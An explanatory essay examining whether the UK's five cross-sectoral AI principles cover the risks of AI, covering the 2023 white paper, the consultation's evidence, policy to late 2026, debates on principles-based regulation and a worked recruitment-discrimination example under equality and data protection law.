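# Whether cross-sectoral AI principles cover the risks of AI, and what they leave out

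## The five British principles and the question asked about them

Cross-sectoral AI principles are short statements of how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI) in every part of the economy, from hospitals to banks to police forces. They state aims, and others write the detailed rules. The UK government published its list in March 2023 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, which is a document that sets out a policy before ministers decide whether to legislate. The list has five principles. The first is safety, security and robustness, and the second is appropriate transparency and explainability. The other three are fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The list builds on earlier principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, and revises a draft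 that ministers published in 2022.

The government then asked the public whether the five principles would cover the risks of AI, and in February 2024 it reported that over half of respondents thought they would. How much weight that result deserves depends on the wording of the principles, who has to apply them, and how the government asked the question.

### The wording of the principles

On safety, security and robustness, the UK government wrote that AI systems "should function in a robust, secure and safe way" from design to decommissioning, and that "risks should be continually identified, assessed and managed". This means that a system should work as its makers intended and withstand attack, and that someone should keep looking for dangers, though the sentence does not specify who. One of the white paper's hypothetical cases shows the kind of failure ministers had in mind. An AI assistant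 finds a dangerous activity on the internet and recommends it without the context of the original website, and the user tries it and gets hurt.

The transparency principle, the shortest of the five, says that "AI systems should be appropriately transparent and explainable." Transparency means passing on information about a system, such as when and for what purpose an organisation uses it. Explainability means how far people can follow how the system reaches its decisions. What counts as appropriate depends on the risk and on what is technically possible, and ministers accepted that it is not always possible to explain an AI system's logic in a form that humans understand. For example, an engineer has to understand a self-driving car's decision-making in detail to test and improve it, while a passenger needs to understand only enough to ride safely. After a crash, a regulator needs to understand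 enough to work out who was responsible.

The fairness principle covers more than discrimination. AI systems "should not undermine the legal rights of individuals or organisations", and they should not "discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes". Ministers left each regulator to describe what fairness means in its own field, guided by existing law, including the Equality Act 2010, data protection law and consumer law. The standard example of unfairness is a lender whose credit-scoring tool has learned from incomplete or biased data and offers people different terms according to race or gender.

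The principle of accountability and governance calls for "effective oversight of the supply and use of AI systems" and for "clear lines of accountability" at every stage of a system's life. An organisation should be able to show who is responsible for what, for instance by keeping records of key decisions, assessing likely impacts in advance or allowing audits. If an automated triage system gives a patient the wrong medical advice and nobody can say whether the clinic or the software company is responsible, the patient may struggle to get any remedy.

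Under the principle of contestability and redress, people who use an AI system or are affected by it should, "where appropriate", be able to challenge an outcome "that is harmful or creates material risk of harm". For example, a job applicant rejected by a shortlisting tool should be able to ask for the decision to be reviewed. But the UK government said the principle would create no new rights or routes to redress for the time being. Regulators would clarify existing routes and encourage companies to make them easier to find.

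### Who applies them

The government gave the principles to Britain's existing regulators and asked each to apply them within its remit, meaning the matters over which it has legal authority. The principles do not bind companies directly. The Information Commissioner's Office deals with personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority with financial firms, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency with medical devices, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission with discrimination. Ministers did not plan to extend any of these remits. They also rejected a new AI regulator, arguing that it would cause confusion and interfere with the work of bodies that already knew their sectors.

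This approach reflects a choice to regulate uses rather than technologies. The UK government argued that the same technique can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same oversight as one that helps to diagnose patients. Even within critical infrastructure, an AI tool that spots scratches on machinery poses little risk. A general rule for all chatbots, or for all infrastructure, would not distinguish these cases, but a regulator that knows the setting can.

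The white paper gives the example of an imaginary firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, that uses AI to shortlist job candidates. The government would encourage the equality regulator, the data protection regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies to write joint guidance. This could tell the firm what information to give, how to look for bias and how to let candidates contest a decision. The firm would then follow the guidance, perhaps with the help of published technical standards. The laws it could be penalised for breaking would be the same as before, chiefly equality and data protection law. Regulators would consider the principles at the start of this process, when they write the guidance.

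At first, regulators would have no legal duty to consider the principles. Ministers feared that "rigid and onerous" legal requirements would hold back innovation and make it harder to adapt as the technology changed. Some regulators had objected that without a statutory basis they might have no authority to consider the principles at all. The white paper therefore raised the possibility of a later duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, "when parliamentary time allows". This duty would have been fairly light, because a regulator would have had to show that it had considered each principle but could still have concluded that its sector needed no action. It would have applied to regulators, not to the firms they oversee, and ministers reserved the right to drop it if the voluntary arrangement worked.

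Dividing the work by sector has an obvious weakness, because some risks belong to no sector or to several. The government proposed a central team to deal with these. It would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new ones, check whether regulators were applying the principles consistently and point out risks that fell between remits. The register was to include unlikely but very serious risks, such as biological threats and risks to human existence from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches people at most kinds of work. The team could suggest ways to close gaps, such as changing a regulator's remit, but the white paper gave it no powers over companies. A first group was working in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology by February 2024, according to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the official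 response to the consultation, which has the same title as the white paper. Ministers also set aside £10 million to improve regulators' skills and tools.

### Developers, deployers and the models they use

Saying that somebody should manage a risk is not much use without knowing who could manage it. The white paper used the term "AI supplier" for everyone from researchers to salespeople. The 2024 response drew a finer distinction, which has become the usual one. A developer designs, builds, trains or adapts an AI model or system. A deployer uses one to provide a product or service to somebody else, who is the end user. There may also be people who are affected by the system without using it, such as a rejected job applicant.

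A model is the trained part of an AI system that turns an input into an output. Some models do one narrow job. A general-purpose model, which the UK government mostly calls a foundation model, has learned from a very large amount of data and can do many tasks. Other companies build their products on it. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the best-known kind. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day, so the models that count as frontier change as the technology improves.

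One product can therefore involve several organisations. A developer trains a general-purpose model, a software company turns it into a recruitment tool, and an accountancy firm buys the tool and uses it on applicants. The accountancy firm, as the deployer, may be the only one of the three that a sector regulator normally deals with, but it may also know the least about how the model behaves. A flaw in the original model can turn up in every product built on it. In 2023 the UK government recognised the difficulty but thought it "premature" to take specific action on general-purpose models. By 2024 it conceded that its approach might miss significant risks from the most capable ones.

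### What the consultation asked and found

The consultation opened with the white paper on 29 March 2023 and closed twelve weeks later. The UK government's *AI regulation* (2023) invited anyone with an interest in the subject to respond. Two of the 33 questions concerned whether the list of principles was complete. Question 5 asked whether people agreed that, "when implemented effectively, the revised cross-sectoral principles will cover the risks" that AI technologies pose. Question 6 asked, "What, if anything, is missing from the revised principles?"

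The government received 409 written responses and reported that over half of respondents agreed that the principles would cover the key risks. At most 275 of those responses could have counted towards this result, which came from question 5. According to an annex to the UK government response, officials first removed 50 duplicates and blanks, which left 359 submissions, and then excluded from the counts 84 emails that did not follow the consultation's questions. Not everyone answered every question. If all 275 answered question 5, 138 would have been enough for a majority, so the result does not show that more than 204 organisations and people endorsed the list. The response gives no exact figure.

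The respondents chose to take part and were not a sample of any particular population. Large businesses, trade associations and trade unions, which the government counted as one group, sent 132 of the 359 submissions. Individuals sent 63, research bodies 39, small and medium-sized firms 37, and charities and campaign groups 28. A number of submissions from the creative industries were identical or nearly so, and mostly concerned copyright. The government warned that the responses "may not be representative of public opinion". Officials also spoke to 364 people at roundtables and other meetings, some of them arranged to reach groups that seldom answer consultations, but those conversations did not produce a count of answers to question 5.

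The wording also changed slightly between the question and the reported result. Question 5 was about "the risks" of AI, but the summary of the answers refers to the "key risks", which is a weaker claim. A few paragraphs later, ministers say that "most respondents" agreed, although the annex reserves "most" for a substantial majority and uses "over half" for anything above 50 per cent. Anyone quoting the result should therefore use its weakest form.

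A bigger difficulty is the phrase "when implemented effectively". Because of this condition, a respondent who expected the regulators to fail could still consistently answer yes to question 5. The UK government reports that those who answered no tended to point to weak enforcement, the lack of a statutory basis, and regulators' shortage of staff and skills. These are doubts about whether the principles would be implemented effectively, and some of those who answered yes may have shared them. A few respondents complained that they could not tell what effective implementation meant. Their complaint was reasonable, because if effective implementation simply means implementation that deals with the risks, the answer to question 5 has to be yes.

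Other answers in the same consultation suggest that the doubts were widespread. Over half of respondents to the question on redress thought that existing ways to contest AI-related harms were inadequate. A majority also disagreed that applying the principles through existing law would divide legal responsibility fairly and effectively. Two of the five principles are about accountability and redress, so many respondents evidently doubted the means of putting those two into practice.

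Question 5 did not list any risks, so it is unclear which ones respondents had in mind. The white paper gave six examples: fake pornographic videos of real people, dangerous advice from a chatbot, biased lending, household devices that record private life, disinformation that weakens trust in democracy, and automated cyberattacks. It also excluded some matters from the framework, including access to data and computing power, environmental sustainability, and the balance between the rights of AI developers and those of people whose work they use. A bank thinking about credit scores and an academic thinking about rogue AI could both tick "agree" and mean different things.

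The consultation is weak evidence that the principles cover the risks of AI. It shows that a fairly broad group of interested organisations looked at the five headings and did not reject them. The objections were mainly about enforcement and capacity, though many respondents also asked for additions such as human rights, most of which the government declined to make.

### British policy up to December 2026

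The five principles came through the consultation unchanged and voluntary, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted. The government kept the proposed duty on regulators "under review" and asked a number of them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024. Labour won the general election that July on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and it repeated the commitment in substance in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned legislation. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October 2026, records that no such legislation has followed. Ministers gained powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them when Rough wrote. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking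 powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the government had also proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged other countries to unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), which is not among the five principles of 2023. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, so Britain ends 2026 without an AI Act. It is hard to establish whether the five principles still guide British regulators. Rough's summary of how Britain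 governs AI safety mentions neither the principles nor a duty to have regard to them, and the white paper now carries a notice that it dates from a previous government.

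## What it takes for a principle to cover a risk

Whatever standing the five principles still have in British government, the claim in question 5 of the consultation is either true or false. It is easier to check when set out as an argument:

- Premise 1: every risk of AI is a risk that somebody will breach at least one of the five principles.
- Premise 2: effective implementation prevents breaches of the principles or remedies them.
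- Conclusion: when implemented effectively, the principles cover every risk of AI.

The government never stated the argument this way, but anyone who agrees with question 5 needs something close to it. The conclusion follows only if the premises are read strictly. Premise 1 has to mean that the harm cannot happen without a breach. If a breach only tends to accompany the harm, preventing the breach may leave the harm in place. For example, a company might hide that its companion chatbot is a machine, and lonely users might come to depend on it. A regulator could end this breach of the transparency principle by making the company tell the truth, but the users might depend on the chatbot as much as before.

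The word "remedies" in premise 2 also needs care, because some harms cannot be undone. A bank can reconsider a loan that it wrongly refused, and the applicant may end up little worse off, but no later decision can help a patient who has died. For irreversible harms, premise 2 supports the conclusion only if somebody acts before the harm occurs.

A critic could therefore refute premise 1 by pointing to a serious harm that occurs even when everyone respects all five principles. To refute premise 2, the critic would need to point to a breach that good implementation neither prevents nor remedies.

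### Which risks count

"Every risk" has to mean every risk on some list, and the UK government had offered only six examples when it put question 5 to the public. In its 2024 response, the government sorted AI risks into societal harms, misuse risks and autonomy risks. The societal harms included job losses, workplace surveillance, discrimination, the use of copyrighted work to train models, false content online and the growth of market power in a few firms. Misuse risks arise when somebody uses AI to do harm, for example to interfere with an election, attack a computer network or design a weapon. Autonomy risks arise if people hand important decisions over to AI, or if AI systems that act with little supervision reduce human control. The government accepted that the likelihood of autonomy risks is debated.

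The three categories in this scheme have no clear place for some ordinary failures. A diagnostic tool may miss a tumour even though nobody has misused it and the doctors using it remain in full control, and the missed tumour is not obviously a societal harm either.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to guide, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliability and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Systemic risks, a term that EU law uses differently, include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The concern about human autonomy is that people may become less independent, whereas the British "autonomy risks" involve machines that act too independently.

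The 2026 report also covers only general-purpose AI, and only risks that emerge at the frontier of its abilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which were all in the 2025 edition. The British fairness principle would therefore address few of the risks in the 2026 report, though it would be one of the most important of the five principles for the risks in the white paper, where biased lending is a leading example.

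The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that gathers risks from many published classifications, is a more inclusive list to compare the principles against. But counting the entries they match would not measure how well they cover the risks. The number of entries depends on how finely the compilers divide the subject, so disinformation might count once or ten times. A principle could also match nine minor entries and miss a tenth that could kill many people.

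Lists differ partly because the researchers who draw them up belong to different communities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt largely with injustice and harms that people already suffer, and the safety papers with what more capable systems might do. The study then used a language model to rate how far each paper engaged with the other field's concerns and combined them with its own. It classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged, and found only 59 that made a serious attempt to connect the two fields. The figure probably overstates the hostility between them, since an author working on a narrow technical problem has no particular reason to discuss the other field, but it suggests that a list drawn from one literature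 will miss much of the other. The two fields overlapped on transparency and weak governance, which are close to the subjects of two of the British principles.

Proving that the principles cover every risk would require a complete list of risks, but a single serious exception is enough to show that they do not. A test therefore needs only harms of clearly different kinds, including the discrimination that Bengio and colleagues leave aside and the malfunctions that have no obvious place in the British scheme.

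### How broadly to read a principle

Whether premise 1 is true depends on how broadly we read each principle. On a narrow reading, the safety principle requires an AI system to work as its makers intended and to withstand attack. A voice-cloning program that a fraudster uses to impersonate somebody's daughter meets that requirement because it works perfectly, so the principle doesn't cover the fraud. But the principle also calls for people to identify, assess and manage risks continually. If that means all risks, it covers the fraud, as well as mass unemployment and the end of the world. Premise 1 is then true, but the other four principles are superfluous because the safety principle already covers every risk.

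In its reply to the consultation, the UK government sometimes favoured broad readings of its principles. When some respondents asked it to add operational resilience, which is an organisation's ability to keep working when something goes wrong, it answered that the principle of safety, security and robustness already covered this. Others wanted the list to include systemic risks and wider societal impacts. The government replied that its central risk team would monitor these, but it did not cite a principle that covered them, which suggests that none of the five did.

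A broader principle makes premise 1 easier to defend but premise 2 harder. The legal scholar Julia Black notes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010) that a driver told to keep below 30 miles an hour has less discretion than one told to drive at a reasonable speed. An instruction to manage all risks leaves far more discretion than either, because managing a risk can mean forbidding the activity, insuring against the loss, warning the public or accepting the risk. One regulator might ban chatbots that offer psychotherapy while another allowed them with a warning label, and both could claim to have followed the principle.

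When a principle is read too broadly, it is no longer clear what would breach it, and implementation cannot prevent breaches that nobody can identify. Broad readings also make the principles conflict more often, because each applies to more cases. The argument for coverage is valid only if the principles are read the same way in both premises. If they are read broadly to decide whether a risk is on the list and narrowly to decide whether firms know what to do, the two premises are about different principles and the conclusion does not follow.

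### Four tests of coverage

A principle may describe a risk accurately and do nothing to reduce it. Four tests help show how far it protects against the risk. First, a reasonable reader must be able to recognise the harm as one the principle concerns. Second, the principle must bind somebody who can reduce the risk. Third, it must specify what that person has to do, clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether they have complied. Fourth, somebody must be able to enforce it before the harm becomes irreparable.

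Suppose a small travel company puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model from an overseas developer, and it recommends a coastal walk that the tide cuts off twice a day. The safety principle names this risk, and the white paper gives a very similar example of dangerous advice from an AI assistant.

The principle is addressed to regulators and does not bind anyone who could do much about the risk. A regulator might send the travel company some guidance, but the company cannot retrain the model and may not know how often it is wrong. The developer is in a better position, but the UK government admitted that many regulators "can struggle to enforce existing rules" on those who design and train the most powerful general-purpose systems.

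The principle also does not specify what anyone must do, such as how many routes the company should check before launch, what error rate is tolerable, or whether a line of small print about tide tables would be enough. Enforcement may also come too late, because a regulator might not hear of the chatbot until the coastguard reports an accident. The walkers or their families might then sue for negligence, but they could have done that without the white paper.

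Fairness does better than safety on the last three tests in this example because the Equality Act already binds employers and gives rejected applicants a claim. A principle can have this kind of legal backing only where a suitable law exists. A risk can therefore be on the list and under control even if the protection comes entirely from existing law.

How quickly enforcement has to work depends on the harm. Enforcement that takes a few months may be acceptable in a dispute over a loan, but it is useless if a developer has released a dangerous model for anyone to download, because no regulator can then recall the copies.

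### What "implemented effectively" could mean

The condition in question 5 has at least two natural readings. One is circular because it counts implementation as effective only if the risks are under control. On that reading, the claim would be just as true of a list whose only principle was "be careful".

On the other reading, implementation is effective if regulators do their present jobs well, which means knowing the principles, writing sensible guidance, investigating complaints promptly and using the powers they have. This makes the claim informative, but it can be false. A medicines regulator might do everything the law allows and still have no authority over a flaw in the same model when an employer uses it for recruitment. Harder work by officials would not remove two difficulties that the UK government has acknowledged. No single regulator's remit neatly covers general-purpose systems,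 because people can use them in so many ways, and the companies deploying them may be badly placed to spot or reduce the risks.

Some evidence suggests that ministers distinguished good implementation from control of the risks. In 2024 they said they would consider legislating only if they doubted that all the relevant parties would implement voluntary measures effectively and also concluded that existing legal powers could not effectively mitigate the risks. The second condition would have added very little to the first if effective implementation had simply meant that the risks were under control. This evidence is indirect, because the passage deals with voluntary measures for the developers of highly capable models, not with the five principles.

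Some respondents may have assumed that regulators would first receive whatever staff, money and legal powers they turned out to need. The government conceded that some regulators had the right expertise and that others were "less prepared". But on that assumption, a yes applied to well-equipped regulators with new powers, not to the arrangement the white paper proposed. A yes could therefore have come from someone who wanted legislation or from someone who endorsed the decision not to legislate.

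The meaning of "effective implementation" also depends on how companies and other users of AI are assumed to behave. If it includes universal compliance, it excludes by definition the fraudsters and careless developers who cause much of the trouble. A fairer assumption is that regulators use their existing powers competently and that firms behave as firms under commercial pressure usually do. The government warned that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. On this reading, premise 2 is a factual claim about institutions, and people have been arguing about such claims since well before 2023.

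### Mittelstadt's argument and the case for principles

Mittelstadt (2019), the best-known sceptic about AI principles, argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that principles work in medicine because of its institutions, most of which AI development lacks. By then governments, companies and other bodies had published at least 84 statements of principles or values for AI, and reviewers had noticed that they were converging on something like the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Many people took this as a good sign. Medicine has used such principles for decades, and they have influenced how doctors are trained and how hospitals make decisions.

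Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to the patient (a legal duty to put another person's interests first). An AI developer has no equivalent of a patient. The people who build a system, buy it and are affected by its decisions may want different things, and a company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. When these parties have to put principles into practice, they compete as much as they cooperate.

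Medicine also has a long record of working out what good conduct is, often after serious failures. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and has since revised it into a detailed document. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the experiments of Nazi doctors, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses. AI developers come from several disciplines that share no such history, and they may never see the people their decisions affect.

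Mittelstadt's argument bears most directly on premise 2 where it says that turning "AI should be fair" into a working system requires somebody to choose a more specific norm, then a technical requirement, with a fresh value judgement at each step. A lender could aim to approve the same share of applicants from each ethnic group, or to give the same answer to applicants with the same income and debts. Both are recognisable ideas of fairness, but they can lead to different decisions, and agreement on the principle does not justify either choice. Philosophers call words such as "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts, meaning that reasonable people interpret them in rival ways, and Mittelstadt argues that agreement on such words can hide deep political disagreement.

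The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise and be sued for malpractice, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually keep working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ethical code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest bodies in the field, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of research on professional codes found that they had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

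This is fairly strong evidence against relying on published principles, but it applies only partly to the British arrangement. The studies are about codes that employees are supposed to follow. The five principles went to regulators, many of which have legal powers and long experience of turning general duties into guidance, so Britain had at least some of what Mittelstadt found missing. The arrangement did less to address the point about common aims, and nothing to address the point about value judgements. Each regulator was to decide what fairness meant in its own field, which leaves the disagreement to regulators instead of developers but doesn't settle it.

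Some of this has changed since 2019. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions are turning some of these practices into law. Most such measures are still voluntary.

There is still a good case for principles. They can give people a starting point for writing more precise rules, which Mittelstadt would not deny. They can also shape a professional culture. "Do no harm" affects which options doctors take seriously and how they regard colleagues who ignore it, even though it is obvious and too vague to determine what a doctor should do about assisted suicide. Principles can change an existing culture too. Medicine used to run largely on the assumption that the doctor knew best, and the principle of respect for autonomy helped replace it with an expectation of informed consent. A principle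 of accountability or fairness might similarly change habits in AI development, such as valuing speed and scale.

Culture matters even where there are rules, because no rulebook can anticipate every decision and people tend to do the minimum when they regard a rule as pointless. A doctor who believes in the patient's right to choose will check that the patient has understood the operation, rather than just collect the signature the rule requires. On this view, principles and binding rules need each other. If a government enforced rules without winning over the engineers, they would complete the checklists and do little more.

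Neither side thinks that principles are enough, so they disagree less than it might seem. The cultural argument is also weakest where Mittelstadt's is strongest, on professional sanctions. A doctor who violates a shared principle risks the contempt of a profession that can end a career, but AI developers belong to no such profession. Principles may well improve conduct in firms that already care about being seen as responsible, but it is harder to see how they would influence firms that do not. So they cannot rescue premise 2, which needs breaches to be prevented or remedied in both kinds of firm.

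### Broad standards and detailed rules

Lawyers have a related debate about whether to regulate through detailed rules, which are usually seen as giving people certainty, or broad principles, which are seen as giving them flexibility. In *Rules and principles*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (2002) argues that rules are more certain when the conduct is simple and stable, but that principles can be more certain when it is complex, changes quickly and involves a lot of money.

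A regulator writes a detailed rule for the products that exist at the time. Firms with enough at stake then design a product that falls just outside the wording, and the regulator adds another rule to catch it. After several rounds, the rulebook is so complicated that nobody can be sure what it requires. Lawyers call what the firms do creative compliance, which means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A duty to treat customers fairly is harder to get around because it applies however the firm has built or labelled the product.

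Principles are attractive for AI because specific rules can fail to cover new kinds of system. A rule requiring developers to test chatbots that give written medical advice would miss one that speaks. In 2024 the UK government suggested that any future duties on the most capable models should depend partly on the computing power used to train them, but added that the thresholds would have to change as the technology did. A principle about safety needs no such adjustment. It applies to a new kind of system from the day of its release, which may be years before anyone drafts a rule for it.

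The most thorough trial of this approach took place in British finance. The Financial Services Authority, then the main regulator of banks and investment firms, had 11 Principles for Business, which required firms, for example, to act with integrity and treat customers fairly. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) lists the authority's reasons for relying on them more heavily: detailed rules had failed to stop firms from selling people unsuitable financial products, principles would last longer in a changing market, senior managers could understand them, and firms would pay more attention to the purpose of regulation. The authority still kept detailed rules, and its handbook ran to several thousand pages.

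Black argues that the financial crisis is not good evidence that detailed rules would have worked, because they did not do particularly well in it either. Many people nevertheless blamed principles-based regulation for having trusted the banks too much. When the authority dropped that label and began to call itself "outcomes-focused", it kept the 11 principles. Its chief executive wanted the supervisors to change, and told them to be "forward thinking, braver, intrusive". The same principles could go with timid or tough supervision, which suggests that nobody can tell from reading a principle how much protection it gives.

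Black distinguishes between formal and substantive principles-based regulation. It is formal when general principles dominate the rulebook, and substantive when the regulator talks to firms about the purpose of a requirement, judges the results and examines how firms manage themselves. Either can exist without the other, since a regulator can apply detailed rules flexibly or reduce a principle to a list of boxes to tick.

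The substantive kind depends on conditions that are difficult to create. Firms have to want to do more than the minimum, and the regulator has to be predictable about punishment. If every small mistake brings a penalty, firms will demand precise instructions to protect themselves, and the principles will turn back into detailed rules. Firms also need strong internal compliance departments, which, according to research Black cites, tended to be the least developed part of financial institutions' controls. Above all, the two sides have to trust each other. Black calls this the ultimate paradox, because principles can help to build trust but do not work unless much of it already exists. Even under these conditions, principles are not much help against people who mean to do harm. A clear rule works better for those who neither know nor care what they ought to do, because the regulator can order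 them to follow it.

The Principles for Business bound financial firms themselves, so the regulator could act against a bank that found a way around a detailed rule but still breached a principle. The British AI principles, by contrast, are closer to another type that Black describes, which is aimed mainly at other regulators and serves to coordinate them. International finance has long worked this way, and Black notes that before the crisis it had too many norms and no systematic way to get anyone to implement them.

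Black prefers a layered system, in which detailed rules settle the cases that regulators already understand and principles catch conduct that the rules miss. The 2023 arrangement allowed regulators to write detailed rules within their remits but did not require them to. Its principles had no legal force of their own, so regulators could not use them to close a gap that a developer found in existing law.

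## Harm to one person from one decision, and the firms behind it

Principles with no legal force of their own can still be useful where strong laws already exist, and Britain has had laws against discrimination in recruitment for half a century. In such a case, the victim is a particular person, a known firm made the decision, and a tribunal can award compensation. If the five principles fail in these cases, they are unlikely to do better against harms with no obvious victim or culprit.

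The UK government included a fictional test case in its 2024 response. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys an off-the-shelf tool that shortlists job candidates from their application forms. A British company, Quantum Talent Technologies, developed the tool from a powerful foundation model, which a developer outside the UK had trained on biased records of past employment. The tool rejects Ms Smith, who is clearly suited to the job. She asks why, gets an unsatisfactory reply from the recruiting manager and files a discrimination claim. The investigation shows that the tool is discriminatory. The government did not specify the kind of discrimination, but suppose that the tool marks women down because the employers in the training data mostly hired men.

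### What the five principles require in this case

The safety principle contributes least. Nobody attacked the tool, and it sorted the forms as its makers intended. The principle does call for people to keep looking for risks, so somebody should compare how many men and women get through. Count Your Pennies could do this with its own applicants, but a small firm may recruit too few people to tell bias from chance. Quantum could compare results across all its customers. The tool would have gone on sale without a regulator's approval. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office told MPs and peers in February 2026 that organisations must consult the office about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that the office has no system of prior approval and "no veto as such" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

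Under the transparency principle, Count Your Pennies should tell applicants that software will sort their forms, and should be able to give Ms Smith the main reasons for her rejection. Data protection law already requires some of this from the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here that is the accountancy firm, and the Information Commissioner's Office could take action against it. But the recruiting manager can pass on only what the firm knows, which may be just a score out of 100. Quantum may know which parts of the form affected the score, and perhaps only the model developer could find out why. Malcolm thought the legal standard was right, but that some companies were more open than others about how they had built their models.

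The fairness principle matters most to Ms Smith, and the Equality Act 2010 supports it. The Act prohibits employers from discriminating, directly or indirectly, when they decide whom to appoint. Indirect discrimination occurs when an employer applies the same practice to everybody, the practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, and the employer cannot justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Ms Smith does not have to show that anyone meant to exclude women, so Count Your Pennies cannot defend itself by showing that it knew nothing about the training data. An employment tribunal would hear her claim. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could support her or use its own powers to gather evidence, and the Information Commissioner's Office could act separately if the firm had processed her data unfairly.

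Under the accountability principle, each firm should know who is responsible for what. Count Your Pennies should have a record of who chose the tool, what they asked the seller and who reviews the results. Data protection law supports this by requiring impact assessments, in which a controller examines the risks of a project before starting it. These records can also help a claimant, because a tribunal may want to know whether the employer checked for bias. Quantum and the model developer should keep similar records, but Ms Smith has no obvious way to make either of them account for its work.

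Under the contestability and redress principle, she should have had a proper review, but a manager gave her an unsatisfactory reply instead. The principle created no new rights, so she has to rely on the tribunal and on what data protection law provides for challenging automated decisions.

The principles do fairly well in this case. They cover everything that went wrong, although Ms Smith's claim comes from the Equality Act, not the white paper. The principles are more likely to help earlier, through guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office updated its guidance on AI and data protection to include fairness, and the UK government cited this as an example of regulators following its approach. An accountancy firm that had read good guidance might have asked Quantum about bias testing before buying the tool, and Ms Smith might have got an interview.

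### The law on automated decisions since February 2026

The rules on automated decisions have recently become more permissive. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force on 5 February 2026 and replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Article 22 had prohibited organisations, with narrow exceptions, from making wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* points out that the new Articles 22A to 22D generally allow such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. It must give people information about the decision and let them put their side, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Ministers described much the same safeguards in 2024, when they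 were promoting an earlier bill.

A tighter restriction remains for significant decisions that rely even partly on special category data, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*. Special category data is sensitive information of the kinds listed in law, including health, religion and ethnic origin. Sex is not on the list, so a tool that marks women down may fall entirely under the more permissive rules.

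Ms Smith can use the safeguards only if the decision was wholly automated, a condition that Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) also mentions in its summary of the regulator's draft guidance. Whether it was wholly automated depends on what the recruiting manager did. If the manager read every form and treated the tool's ranking as one opinion among others, a person made the decision. If the manager read only the forms that the tool had put through, nobody at the firm considered Ms Smith's, and there is a good argument that her rejection was automated even though a person chose among the remaining candidates. A firm might also try to avoid the safeguards by paying somebody to click through the rejections. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for the law to be clearer on this point, and its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights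 risks* (2026) says that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not enough to make human involvement meaningful.

The 2025 Act relaxed the rules for organisations but also strengthened the regulator. Malcolm told the committee that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) would be able to compel witnesses and require a third-party technical report at the provider's expense. An investigator could use such a report to find out how Quantum had tested its tool. The ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The Act requires organisations to have a procedure for data protection complaints from 19 June 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). It is too early to know whether applicants will be better or worse off overall. The new rules do not apply to decisions made before 5 February, and the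 ICO began consulting on its guidance only at the end of March.

### Finding out, proving it and paying for it

In the government's story, Ms Smith has advantages that real applicants may lack. She is so well qualified that her rejection looks odd, she is able to bring a claim, and the investigation finds the fault.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that people are often unaware that somebody is using AI in a way that affects their rights. Its inquiry took more than a year, with ten hearings and over 70 written submissions. It heard, for example, about systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee did not measure how often undisclosed use happens, which would be difficult because the people affected can't report what they don't know about. But its conclusion is plausible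 for recruitment in particular, because a candidate with an average CV would probably put a rejection down to the competition.

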